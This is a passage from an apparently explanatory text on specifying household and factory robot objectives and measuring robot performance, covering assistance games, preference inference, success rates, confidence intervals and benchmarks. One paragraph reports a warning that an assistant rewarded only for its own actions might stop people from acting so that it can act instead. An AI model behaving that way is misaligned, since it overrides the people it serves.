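In a home with wine glasses, the two histories lead to different behaviour. After the plastic-cup test, rushing has an expected score of 8.5 and careful work scores 9, so the robot should be careful. After the test with glasses, rushing has an expected score of about 9.6, so the robot should rush. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule and choose the plan with the best worst case. Under that rule the robot should be careful after either test, since the worst score is 9 for careful work and 7 for rushing.

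"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot that took the reward literally often drove through lava, while the one that treated the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted mostly avoided it. The method did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

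Another test resembles the factory robot's problem with crooked parts. Two sensors agreed throughout training, then disagreed about certain squares on the test map. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the other robot went to squares that both identified. A factory could likewise refuse to count a part as loaded when the machine's sensor detects it but a camera shows that it is crooked.

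Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even things that would be valuable. It also works only if the list of candidate objectives includes one close to the true objective. In the kitchen example, neither A nor B covers the grandfather's tablets, so the robot would not learn to protect them however much evidence it gathered about glasses.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as efficiently as they would with nobody watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone has left the pot on the hot plate.

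An *assistance game* models a person teaching a robot what she wants. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities based on what she does. Both gain if the robot learns θ, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

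Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she maximizes the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this of her infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. When the person and robot use the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

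A parent teaching a kitchen robot might carry a plastic cup carelessly and then a wine glass carefully to show the difference, even if only the glass needed moving. In simulated navigation with 500 random objectives, the robot estimated the objective better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations.

For years, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten or fewer possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 200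 to 158. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

During this work, the team tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can act instead. A kitchen robot that earns points only for items it clears itself would have the same incentive to keep the grandfather from loading the dishwasher.

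A house in Minecraft is a much easier objective than a happy family because every block is either right or wrong, and the team could train on a library of finished houses. The theory also requires a lot from the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual assumption that the person and the robot both know the robot's starting beliefs, which few families could describe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for repeated interaction, but they prescribe a strategy for the human as well as for the assistant.

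### What the state of a room shows

The state of a room can give a robot some evidence of what people want before anyone demonstrates anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have knocked the vase over by now if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase suggests that she has been avoiding it. The carpet gives no such clue, because it would look the same whether or not she minded stepping on it.

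For each candidate reward, the software in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) calculates how probable the present state of the room would be if Alice had been acting on that reward, adding up the probabilities of all the routes she could have taken. It keeps the reward that makes the observed room most probable and adds it, with a weight, to the reward the designer wrote. The clues come from conditions that take effort to maintain, such as an intact vase. Letting the vase get dusty takes no effort, so the software would infer little from the dust.

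Impact penalties protect the vase too, but they discourage changes that people want. In another test, a toy train stops unless someone replaces its battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and when the robot arrived, one was gone and the train was running. The software inferred that she wants the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery although its written reward involved only a door. Under the two penalty methods, using up a battery counted as damage, so the robot let the train stop. However, the software also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, since that would explain the missing one equally well.

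The method broke a vase that was far from any sensible route for Alice, while both penalty methods left it intact. Alice was unlikely to break that vase even if she didn't care about it, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. Similarly, the crystal on a kitchen's top shelf may be intact only because people rarely go near it.

The kitchen robot starts work when the table is covered in dirty plates, so its software might conclude that the family likes the table that way. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a similar conflict, between a messy room and a written reward for cleanliness, and say that ideally the robot would ask the person it serves. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends this way of inferring preferences by simulating backwards from what the robot observes, but the method still needs some other source of reward information.

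### How inference fails

The formula for human error treats mistakes as random, so they average out over many observations. Laidlaw and colleagues compared such models with real Minecraft players. Two simulated builders trained to maximise reward had finished 79% and 82% of a house after three minutes, while the real players had finished 25%. These builders also predicted a player's next action poorly. Models that imitated recorded players predicted much better, and adding some planning made them build at a human pace. If people chat while clearing up and work slowly, a kitchen robot that expects near-perfect efficiency could mistake their slowness for a preference about where the plates should be.

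People also act on false beliefs, as when someone puts a cup in the dishwasher because she wrongly thinks it is dishwasher-safe. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) argues that software can still infer what she wants from her choices, as long as its model of how people choose allows for false beliefs.

A robot may also misjudge which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the factory, a worker with a bad shoulder might take parts only from the near side of the bin, and a robot that assumes he could reach them all would learn to avoid the far side.

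The team simulated a person demonstrating routes across grids with lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes she could have shown. They tried five kinds of error, with 24 cases each, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list. The median loss was zero for every kind. The mean was between −0.04 and 0.23 for four kinds, but 2.06 for the fifth, where the worst case reached 24.7. In the fifth kind, the robot's list included a best route that the person could not take, and left out some routes that she could. For example, she might choose the better of two poor routes. If every other route on the robot's list is better than the one she chose, the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

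Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But their final test shows that a generous list can also mislead the robot. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra route caused a loss of 0.67.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study people who write a reward for a robot but misunderstand how the robot works. For example, a supervisor wants the robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but she mixes them up. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch, so no single "true" reward function works both in her picture and in reality. This is a problem for inverse reward design, which is meant to find such a function.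 However, her expectation that the robot will end up safe still applies in reality.

One method needs a model of what the user believes about the robot. From that model, it lists the states that the best plans would never visit, which the user may want the robot to avoid, and the states they would always visit, which may be her goals. It then searches for a plan that avoids the first set and visits the second in the robot's real surroundings. If no such plan exists, it asks the user about the states that prevent one.

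On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, this took between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison favours the new method, because its simulated user answered every question correctly and the researchers supplied the user's beliefs in advance. In a real kitchen, a parent might leave medicines out of the instructions because she thinks the robot's arm can't reach them, and nobody could give the robot that belief in advance.

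### Whose preferences count

Most of this research assumes one person with one objective. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) considers a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Impossibility results from voting theory apply here, and people may gain by misleading the robot. Suppose keeping the leftovers is worth 3 points to the father and throwing them away is worth 2 to his daughter. The robot should keep them, but if she behaves as though throwing them away were worth 5 to her, the robot will throw them away. The paper examines how far people are deterred from misleading the robot when a false demonstration means giving up something they want. If the daughter has to demonstrate her preference by throwing away food she would have liked for lunch, she has less reason to exaggerate it.

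Adding up points also gives the toddler's wish to hold a knife the same weight as anyone else's, and inference can't determine how much weight it should get. It seems better to divide the decisions. The grandfather decides about his tablets and a guest about her own plate, while the parents decide what the children may tell the robot to do. The buyer can set the routine, but paying for the robot shouldn't entitle anyone to have it take food from a person who is still eating. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on home robots, similarly describes ownership as information that limits what a robot may do with someone's belongings.

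*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes gradual argumentation for things that nobody owns, such as the noise level after nine. This technique assigns a numerical strength to the reasons for and against each option. The family could at least inspect those reasons, which is harder with a sum of inferred points.

Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a robot can follow a known preference. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) lists 37 preferences, including moving more slowly, picking things up by the handle and keeping food in the upper drawer, but none concerns two users who disagree. *Pack It My Way* (2026) studied how people communicate packing preferences to a robot through a human expert or a voice agent. Its 12 participants were recruited at a university and played residents in sessions of about 90 minutes, so they never had to live with how things were packed.

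In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes in which values conflict, such as one with water on the hallway floor and a woman crying nearby, and had ten vision-language models choose the robot's next action from a list. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. They picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when the instructions named a value that matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the named value conflicted with that choice. Picking at random would score about 20%, so telling such a robot to put privacy first might not noticeably change what it does.

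The fault seems fixable, since training one model on part of the dataset raised its score on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%. But image generators and language models produced the scenes, including the residents' reactions, so the results measure whether a model follows an instruction about values, not what real households want.

### When to ask

A robot can ask about what observation leaves unclear, and the two kitchen objectives show how much asking helps. After the plastic-cup test, the robot's best choice without asking is to work carefully, which scores 9. If it asks, half the time it learns that broken glasses don't matter and scores 10 by rushing. Otherwise it works carefully and scores 9, so the average is 9.5. Asking therefore gains half a point at one meal, and the robot shouldn't ask if the interruption does the family more harm than that. If the answer holds for 90 meals,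 asking once gains 45 points.

A robot should favour questions about lasting rules. One method reviewed in *PARAssist* (2026) watches a person arrange objects, then asks clarifying questions to learn preferences that generalise. A robot can also skip questions that most homes would answer the same way. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) similarly separates 15 easily mislaid items into those with a fairly fixed place and those whose location depends on who lives in the home.

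Even a few questions could be too many at dinner. Mechergui and Sreedharan's simulated user never got tired of answering, but a parent with a crying toddler would probably be saying yes without thinking by the fourth question. Corrections interrupt less, because people make them only when something is wrong, but by then the glass may already be broken. It makes sense for the kitchen robot to ask before doing anything irreversible and to learn the rest from corrections. It can ask the parents about lasting rules at a quiet moment, and ask a diner with a half-full plate whether they have finished.

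## Choosing metrics and running enough trials

Someone has to measure how often the kitchen robot does its job, whether its objective comes from a written specification or from the family's answers. The usual measure is the *success rate*, the share of runs that meet the success criterion. Before relying on it, a buyer should know what it leaves out and how many runs it is based on.

### What a success rate leaves out

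Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested learned policies on physical robots to show how much information a single success rate leaves out. In one task, two arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The weakest of three policies succeeded in 4 of 23 runs, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Most of its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. A developer who saw only the 17% success rate might discard a policy that needs work on one step. The team therefore recommends a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each stage that the evaluator answers during the run.

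Two policies can also have nearly the same success rate and fail in different ways. When the robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, one policy succeeded 13 times in 20 and the other 14 times. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too soon. The second picked the bar up every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar down elsewhere. In a kitchen, a robot that can't grasp a glass may leave it on the table, while one that puts it down in the wrong place could leave it on a hot stove.

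The rate also depends on what counts as success. Three members of the team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the empty cup over while setting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The team advises that the person who designs the behaviour should write the criterion and someone else should apply it, because the second person will notice what is ambiguous. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It put in all the bottles and also an orange, which technically still completes the task.

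Even two clear successes can differ a lot. In a bowl-pushing test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one successful run took 4 seconds, while another with the same policy took 15 seconds because the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it.

### Eight measurements

A short list of measurements covers most of what a success rate misses, but each of them can mislead too.

| Metric | What it captures | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
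|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs that meet the criterion | Speed, manner and how close a run came to failing | It rises if testers choose easy tables or drop the runs the robot refused |
| Time to success | How long people wait | Runs that never finish, unless the analyst keeps them in | The average improves when slow runs turn into failures |
| Throughput | Successful runs per hour | Whether anyone needs more output | It looks better if the hour excludes jams, resets and charging |
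| Interventions per hour | How often the robot needs a person | How long each rescue takes | A slower robot needs fewer per hour, and so does one that nobody watches |
| Quality of execution | Smoothness, noise, accuracy of placement | Whether the job got done | A smooth movement can end in the wrong place |
| Damage | Breakages and repairs | Damage that appears later, such as a hairline crack | A total in money undercounts things the owner can't replace |
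| Near misses | Close calls, which are more common than injuries | How bad the injury would have been | The count rises when better sensors detect more of them |
| Injuries | The harm that matters most | Nearly all information about risk while the count is zero | Zero injuries in a small trial looks like proof of safety |

Throughput and interventions are best measured together. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can stay powered for a whole shift and still have poor autonomous productivity if a person repeatedly has to intervene. Suppose the factory robot takes 45 seconds per part, or 80 parts an hour. If it jams four times an hour and a worker takes five minutes to clear each jam, it works for only 40 minutes of the hour and loads about 53 parts, but a supplier who measures only the time when the arm is moving would report 80.

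Whoever sets the metric also has to choose what to divide the number of interventions by. If the kitchen robot works at half speed, its interventions per hour fall by half even though each meal needs as much help as before, so the family should count interventions per meal. A plant that pays for staff time might prefer minutes of help per thousand parts. Giving staff a target for interventions can also distort the count, because they may stop recording some.

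Not every robot needs all eight. The sets below keep what bears on the two objectives, and the numbers in them are invented.

| | Kitchen robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Meals after which dishes, leftovers and table are all as specified, out of all meals when someone asked the robot to clear | Parts seated straight and undamaged, out of all parts attempted |
| Time to success | Share of meals finished within ten minutes | Share of parts seated within 40 seconds, the drill's own pace |
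| Throughput | None: the family has three tables a day | Good parts per scheduled hour, with no credit above 90 |
| Interventions | Per 100 meals, with stops and corrections listed separately | Minutes of staff help per 1,000 parts |
| Quality | Noise after nine in the evening | Distance of each part from its correct position |
| Damage | Breakages per 1,000 meals | Scrapped parts and machine repairs per 10,000 parts |
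| Near misses | Times a held knife came within 60 cm of a person, where the limit is 50 | Times someone opened the fence while the arm was moving |
| Injuries | Any injury, per 100,000 meals | Any injury, per 100,000 hours that people work near the robot |

The factory can collect most of these from equipment it already has, such as the drill's sensor and the scrap bin. The family can't, and will probably record only breakages and injuries. The rest have to come from the robot's own sensors or from tests before sale, so the kitchen robot's maker should count them in a test kitchen with people in it.

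Setting a minimum standard for each of the eight numbers is usually easier to defend than combining them into one score, because choosing the weights would bring back all the difficulties of a reward function. For example, the plant could reject any version that scraps more than 5 parts in 10,000 and then choose the fastest of those that remain.

### Scoring safety separately

Several recent benchmarks score each run separately for task success and safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) sorts runs into four groups by whether the robot completed the task and whether it kept the safety rules. Its main figure is the share of runs in which the robot did both. A robot that never moves would score perfectly on safety alone, so the benchmark also calculates violations for only those runs in which the robot touched something relevant to the task.

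That correction can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two kitchen robots each have 100 runs. The first touches the dishes in every run and breaks a safety rule in 20. The second freezes in 80 runs and breaks a rule in 10 of the other 20. The second has the lower violation rate overall, 10% against 20%, but it breaks a rule in 50% of the runs in which it acts, compared with 20% for the first.

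Robots that complete more tasks aren't necessarily safer. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies and found that in 23.9% of all runs, the robot completed the task but violated the safety requirement. GR00T had the lowest rate of unsafe final states, 39.33%, but also the lowest success rate. Cosmos3 and π0.5 completed more tasks but more often left the scene unsafe or unstable. This may be partly because a robot that never places a glass can't leave it balanced on the edge of a shelf.

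*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for opportunity by using software to count each occasion on which a rule applies, such as when the robot grasps an object, and dividing the number of violations by the number of occasions. The researchers tested seven policies in simulation on 90 kitchen and tabletop tasks. Even after this adjustment, higher task success did not necessarily mean safer behaviour, and successful runs still contained violations.

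These results are enough to rule out using the success rate as a measure of safety. If the kitchen robot's maker improves success from 80% to 90%, it still has to test whether the gripper stays a safe distance from people when it holds a knife. The results don't show that skill makes robots dangerous, because the benchmarks compare only a few policies, which differ in many ways besides skill.

### How far to trust a success rate

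Suppose the kitchen robot clears 45 tables in 50 runs. Its success rate in the test is 90%, but another 50 runs would probably give a different number. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard version for successes and failures. With success rate *p̂*, *n* runs and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

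[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 45 successes in 50 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 79% to 96%. The robot might fail at one table in 25 or at one in five, and a family would notice the difference within two weeks. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 60% to 98%, and with 450 in 500 it is 87% to 92%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

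NVIDIA makes the same point using the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly more conservative. An observed rate of 90% gives a range of 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 runs, and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, calculates that an interval of plus or minus five points needs about 380 runs. That figure applies to a success rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. About 140 runs would be enough for a rate near 90%.

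Comparing two policies takes more runs than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs. In the pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the top-scoring policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and the second in 11 of 17, a gap of almost 19 points, but the team still calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, there would have been almost no doubt, so a percentage is of little use without the number of runs.

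These calculations account only for chance variation, and they are valid only if the test runs are a fair sample of the robot's future work. A thousand runs with the same six plastic cups would give a narrow interval, but the result wouldn't apply to wine glasses.

### Showing that injuries are rare

With rare events, the difficulty is that a test usually records none. If each run causes an injury with probability *p*, and runs are independent, the chance of getting through *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

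(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 50 runs without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the maker needs about 300,000 runs with no injury at all. If one injury occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

At three meals a day, one family would need 274 years to collect 300,000 runs, but a thousand families would need 100 days. The factory robot, at 90 parts an hour, would reach 300,000 in about 3,300 hours. But nobody reaches into its workspace while it is behind a fence, so its record there would be no evidence about what happens when people do.

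Even one injury per 100,000 meals may not be good enough. In a million homes with three meals a day, that rate would mean 30 injuries every day. The maker would need a far lower rate, and it can't collect the evidence for one before selling any robots. Whenever it changes the policy, the old record also no longer applies to the current robot. With a thousand test homes and a new version every month, the maker would have about 90,000 meals of data on each version, enough to show a rate below 1 in 30,000.

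The same calculation applies to the budget of one broken glass in 1,000 meals. A maker could require 3,000 meals in a row without a breakage, but a robot that breaks a glass every 2,000 meals on average, well within the budget, would pass only about 22% of the time. A longer test that permits a few breakages is fairer.

Near misses help because they are more common than injuries. If a robot's knife came within 60 cm of a person 400 times under the old version and 200 times under the new one, over the same number of meals, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But estimating injuries from near misses requires knowing how often near misses lead to injuries, and nobody knows that for a new kind of robot. Near misses and injuries may also have different causes. For example, a robot could learn to keep its knives away from people and still injure someone by running over their foot.

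### Stopping a test early

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance. Robot tests are slow, so developers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they check the result after every run and stop the first time it appears significant, they will declare a winner far more than 5% of the time when the two policies being compared are equally good.

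Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test that permits looking after every run. It keeps a score for the evidence that the new policy is better than the old one. The score *X* starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the software updates it:

*X*(new) = *X*(old) × (1 + ξ × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the results of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how much each pair counts. The team stops and declares the new policy better when *X* reaches 20.

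If ξ = 0.5 and the team counts only success or failure, *X* is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version of the kitchen robot succeeds and halved when only the old version does. *X* doesn't change when both succeed or both fail. Eight wins for the new version without a loss bring *X* to 25.6, which ends the test. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the new version is no better, *X* doesn't grow on average, and a theorem in probability shows that the chance of *X* ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. The real method adjusts ξ as results come in, using only earlier pairs, to detect a true difference sooner.

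Snyder and colleagues applied several such methods to 500 existing runs on physical robots, in which two policies had each attempted five tasks 50 times. When they scored only success and failure, the best method needed 376 of the 500 runs to compare the policies. When they gave partial credit for each completed step, their new method needed 286. An older general method needed only 260 with the same partial-credit scores, so most of the saving on these runs came from the more detailed score. On an apple-cutting task, 50 runs of each policy were too few to separate them by success rate, but 29 were enough with partial credit. In a set of 2,000 simulated runs, the new method needed 598 with partial credit.

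However, partial credit can favor a policy that finishes fewer tasks. The scores gave every step equal weight, so a policy could score higher just by doing the early steps more reliably. The kitchen robot shouldn't get five-sixths credit for putting five plates away and leaving the sixth on the floor.

### Comparing policies blind

Evaluators who know which policy is running may place objects a little more conveniently for the one they built. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by hiding which policy was which. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, requested two policies from a central server. Each evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. They then recorded a progress score from 0 to 100 for each policy, which policy they preferred, and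 why.

The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies, and a statistical model converted their preferences into a ranking. In the model's basic form, each policy has a strength θ, and the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)), so a policy whose strength is 1 higher than another's is preferred about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard each kind of task is and for policies that do unusually well on some tasks.

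To check the ranking, RoboArena also had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the full results better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough to give a good ranking. The conventional test probably did worse because its few tasks represented the policies' abilities poorly, whereas each comparison in RoboArena could use a new scene.

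Evaluators also regularly preferred one policy over another that they had given the same progress score, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. These preferences may be useful for evaluating home robots, although an older resident might prefer the slower one.

A ranking can't show whether the best policy is good enough to sell, so the kitchen robot's maker still needs a success rate and a count of breakages. Atreya and colleagues also haven't tested what happens if evaluators cheat. They warn that developers could eventually optimise for the ranking itself, though they think this is less likely while policies are so limited.

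Blind comparison and early stopping work well together. Snyder and colleagues applied their test to four of the RoboArena policies, with 641 runs each. The test needed about 1,420 of the roughly 2,560 runs to rank all four policies, and only 18 runs of the weakest policy to separate it from the rest.

### Recording how long each success took

A success rate measured with a time limit depends on the limit. Suppose one kitchen robot clears 70% of tables in three minutes and never finishes the rest, while another clears 95% but always takes eight minutes. With a five-minute limit, the first robot's success rate is 70% and the second's is 0%. With the specification's ten-minute limit, the first robot's rate is still 70%, but the second's is 95%.

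Arkhangelskiy avoids choosing a time limit by recording when each success happens and plotting the share of items the robot has placed by each point in time. The curve shows both speed and reliability. If the robot loses an item for good, that item's time counts as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. A run that merely ran out of time counts as unfinished, because the robot might still have succeeded.

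The test resembled the factory robot's job. An arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the operator didn't know which of four policies was running. For comparison, people steered the same arm by remote control. *Human-relative throughput* is the people's average time per item divided by the policy's, with each lost item counted as 240 seconds.

| Policy | Items placed within 30 seconds | Human-relative throughput | Chance of beating a person's time on an item | Runs ending in a safety stop |
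|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 47% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 13.3% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 44% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 2.0% |

ACT, π0.5 and GR00T each come first in one of the first three columns. ACT has more very quick successes than the other two but loses more time overall, so its curve crosses theirs. None of the tests could distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. A fourth policy, SmolVLA, was clearly the worst, and 18.6% of its runs ended in a safety stop. Even the best policies took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm.

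The robot's purpose should determine which column matters. If a drill needs a part every 40 seconds, delivering one in five seconds doesn't help, so the share of parts seated within 40 seconds would matter to the factory and the chance of beating a person hardly would. The factory's engineer should choose the column before seeing the results. Otherwise, a supplier can pick the one in which its own policy scores best.

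Curves can also reveal a difference with fewer runs. A test based on the largest vertical gap between two curves distinguished ACT from GR00T with 25 runs per object and from π0.5 with 30. Tests based on the success rate at 30 or 60 seconds detected neither difference within 30 runs per object. The gap shows only that two policies differ, so somebody still has to decide which difference matters. The results come from one arm, one kind of task and default training settings, so they are weak evidence about which policy is best in general.

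### Testing under varied conditions

The starting position can matter more than the policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each one five times from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been tested more often from the easy positions, it would have looked far better.

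After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team reran the first policy from four of the same starting positions. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those positions, but it failed in all eight new runs. If its success rate were still 65%, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The team noticed the problem only because it had recorded the starting positions. Arkhangelskiy similarly found that switching which side the camera and the bin were on changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between GR00T and π0.5.

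A home changes more than a laboratory, so the kitchen robot's tests have to include deliberate changes. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, list 22 kinds of change and sort them by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot has to move. For the kitchen robot, a new tablecloth changes only what it sees. "Clear everything except Grandpa's plate" changes both the instruction and the task. A greasy plate may look the same as a clean one but needs a firmer grip. In more than 1,600 runs covering 14 of these kinds, the team found that openly available policies often struggled with changes in wording and meaning.

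Changes in appearance also affect success rates. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite work in which new lighting and camera positions reduced success by 30–50%. They propose varying the position and number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera position.

Testing every combination of conditions isn't practical. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations, and 50 runs of each would take 12,150 runs. Gao and colleagues change one condition at a time from a basic task, which would take 11 sets of runs, or 550 runs, but this misses combinations such as a wine glass in dim light. NVIDIA varies many conditions at once in simulation, then estimates which are most associated with failure. Its benchmark, RoboLab, has 120 tabletop tasks with vague, ordinary and specific versions of each instruction. Vague instructions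 consistently led to failures, and too much detail sometimes made performance worse. No policy managed more than four complex steps in a row.

Simulation makes thousands of runs practical, but a simulated plate may not slip as a real one does. A sensible plan is to use simulation to find the conditions that cause failures, then do the physical runs under those conditions. The maker should report those physical results separately, because the success rate on hard cases will be lower than in ordinary use.

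Conditions can also change during the job. *Pickalo* (2026) tested a low-cost bin-picking system in 30 half-hour runs that each started with about 350 objects. The system reached a median of 600 picks an hour with a 97% success rate. Performance fell in the last ten minutes because the remaining objects lay near the bin's edges, where the gripper had trouble reaching them. A supplier who refilled the bin every ten minutes would report a better figure for the same robot. The factory robot's test should therefore run from a full bin to an empty one, unless the plant keeps the bin full.

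### The figures companies publish

Company papers mostly give success rates from small tests. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers published between 2023 and 2025, including papers from NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence. They typically reported 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or statistical comparisons between paired runs. NVIDIA tested GR00T N1 on physical robots with five objects and three attempts each, or 15 runs per task. If a robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The one exception he found was a Toyota Research Institute study, which used 50 physical runs per condition, blind comparisons and proper statistics.

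Another published measure is duration, such as Physical Intelligence's 13-hour espresso run. Long runs are worth reporting because they can expose faults that a two-minute test misses. But duration alone doesn't show how many cups the robot made, how many it spoiled, or how often somebody helped. The company reported its throughput gain relative to an earlier policy, but a café owner would need the number of cups per hour.

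Picks per hour, the usual figure for factories and warehouses, may be calculated rather than measured. *RoboBPP* (2025), a benchmark for packing boxes, calls its figure theoretical. It calculates the time per pick by adding the software's decision time, the path length divided by an average speed of 0.34 metres per second, and a fixed two seconds for grasping and releasing. With a path of 1.7 metres and a decision time of 0.2 seconds, each pick takes 7.2 seconds, or 500 picks an hour. The formula is reasonable for comparing packing methods, but it leaves out dropped items and jams, so a plant that planned its shifts around it would fall behind.

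A percentage may also refer to single steps rather than whole jobs. A robot described as "98% reliable" could then fail at most of its jobs. *Physical AI* calculates that a job of 50 independent steps, each with a 98% success rate, succeeds only about 36% of the time.

Sales figures measure how many robots were sold, not how much work they finished. A buyer cannot learn from any of these numbers how often a robot fails, needs help, breaks something or hurts someone over months in an ordinary factory or home, which is what matters most in daily use.

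Suppose the factory robot's maker announces "200,000 parts loaded". One robot scheduled for 2,500 hours would have averaged 80 parts an hour, close to what the drill can take, but four robots over the same period would have averaged only 20 an hour each, leaving the drills idle most of the time. The plant should also ask how many parts were crooked, how many minutes staff spent helping, how often the maker changed the software, and whether the count includes weeks when the robot was under repair.

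## Choosing who or what judges each run

Before the kitchen robot's maker can report a success rate for 1,000 meals, someone or something has to judge whether each meal went well. Wan and colleagues sort verifiers by the source of the judgment: a person, a written rule, a trained model, or a signal from the robot's own policy. The choice affects how much each judgment costs, whether it arrives in time to prevent an accident, and which mistakes go undetected.

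### Four sources of judgment

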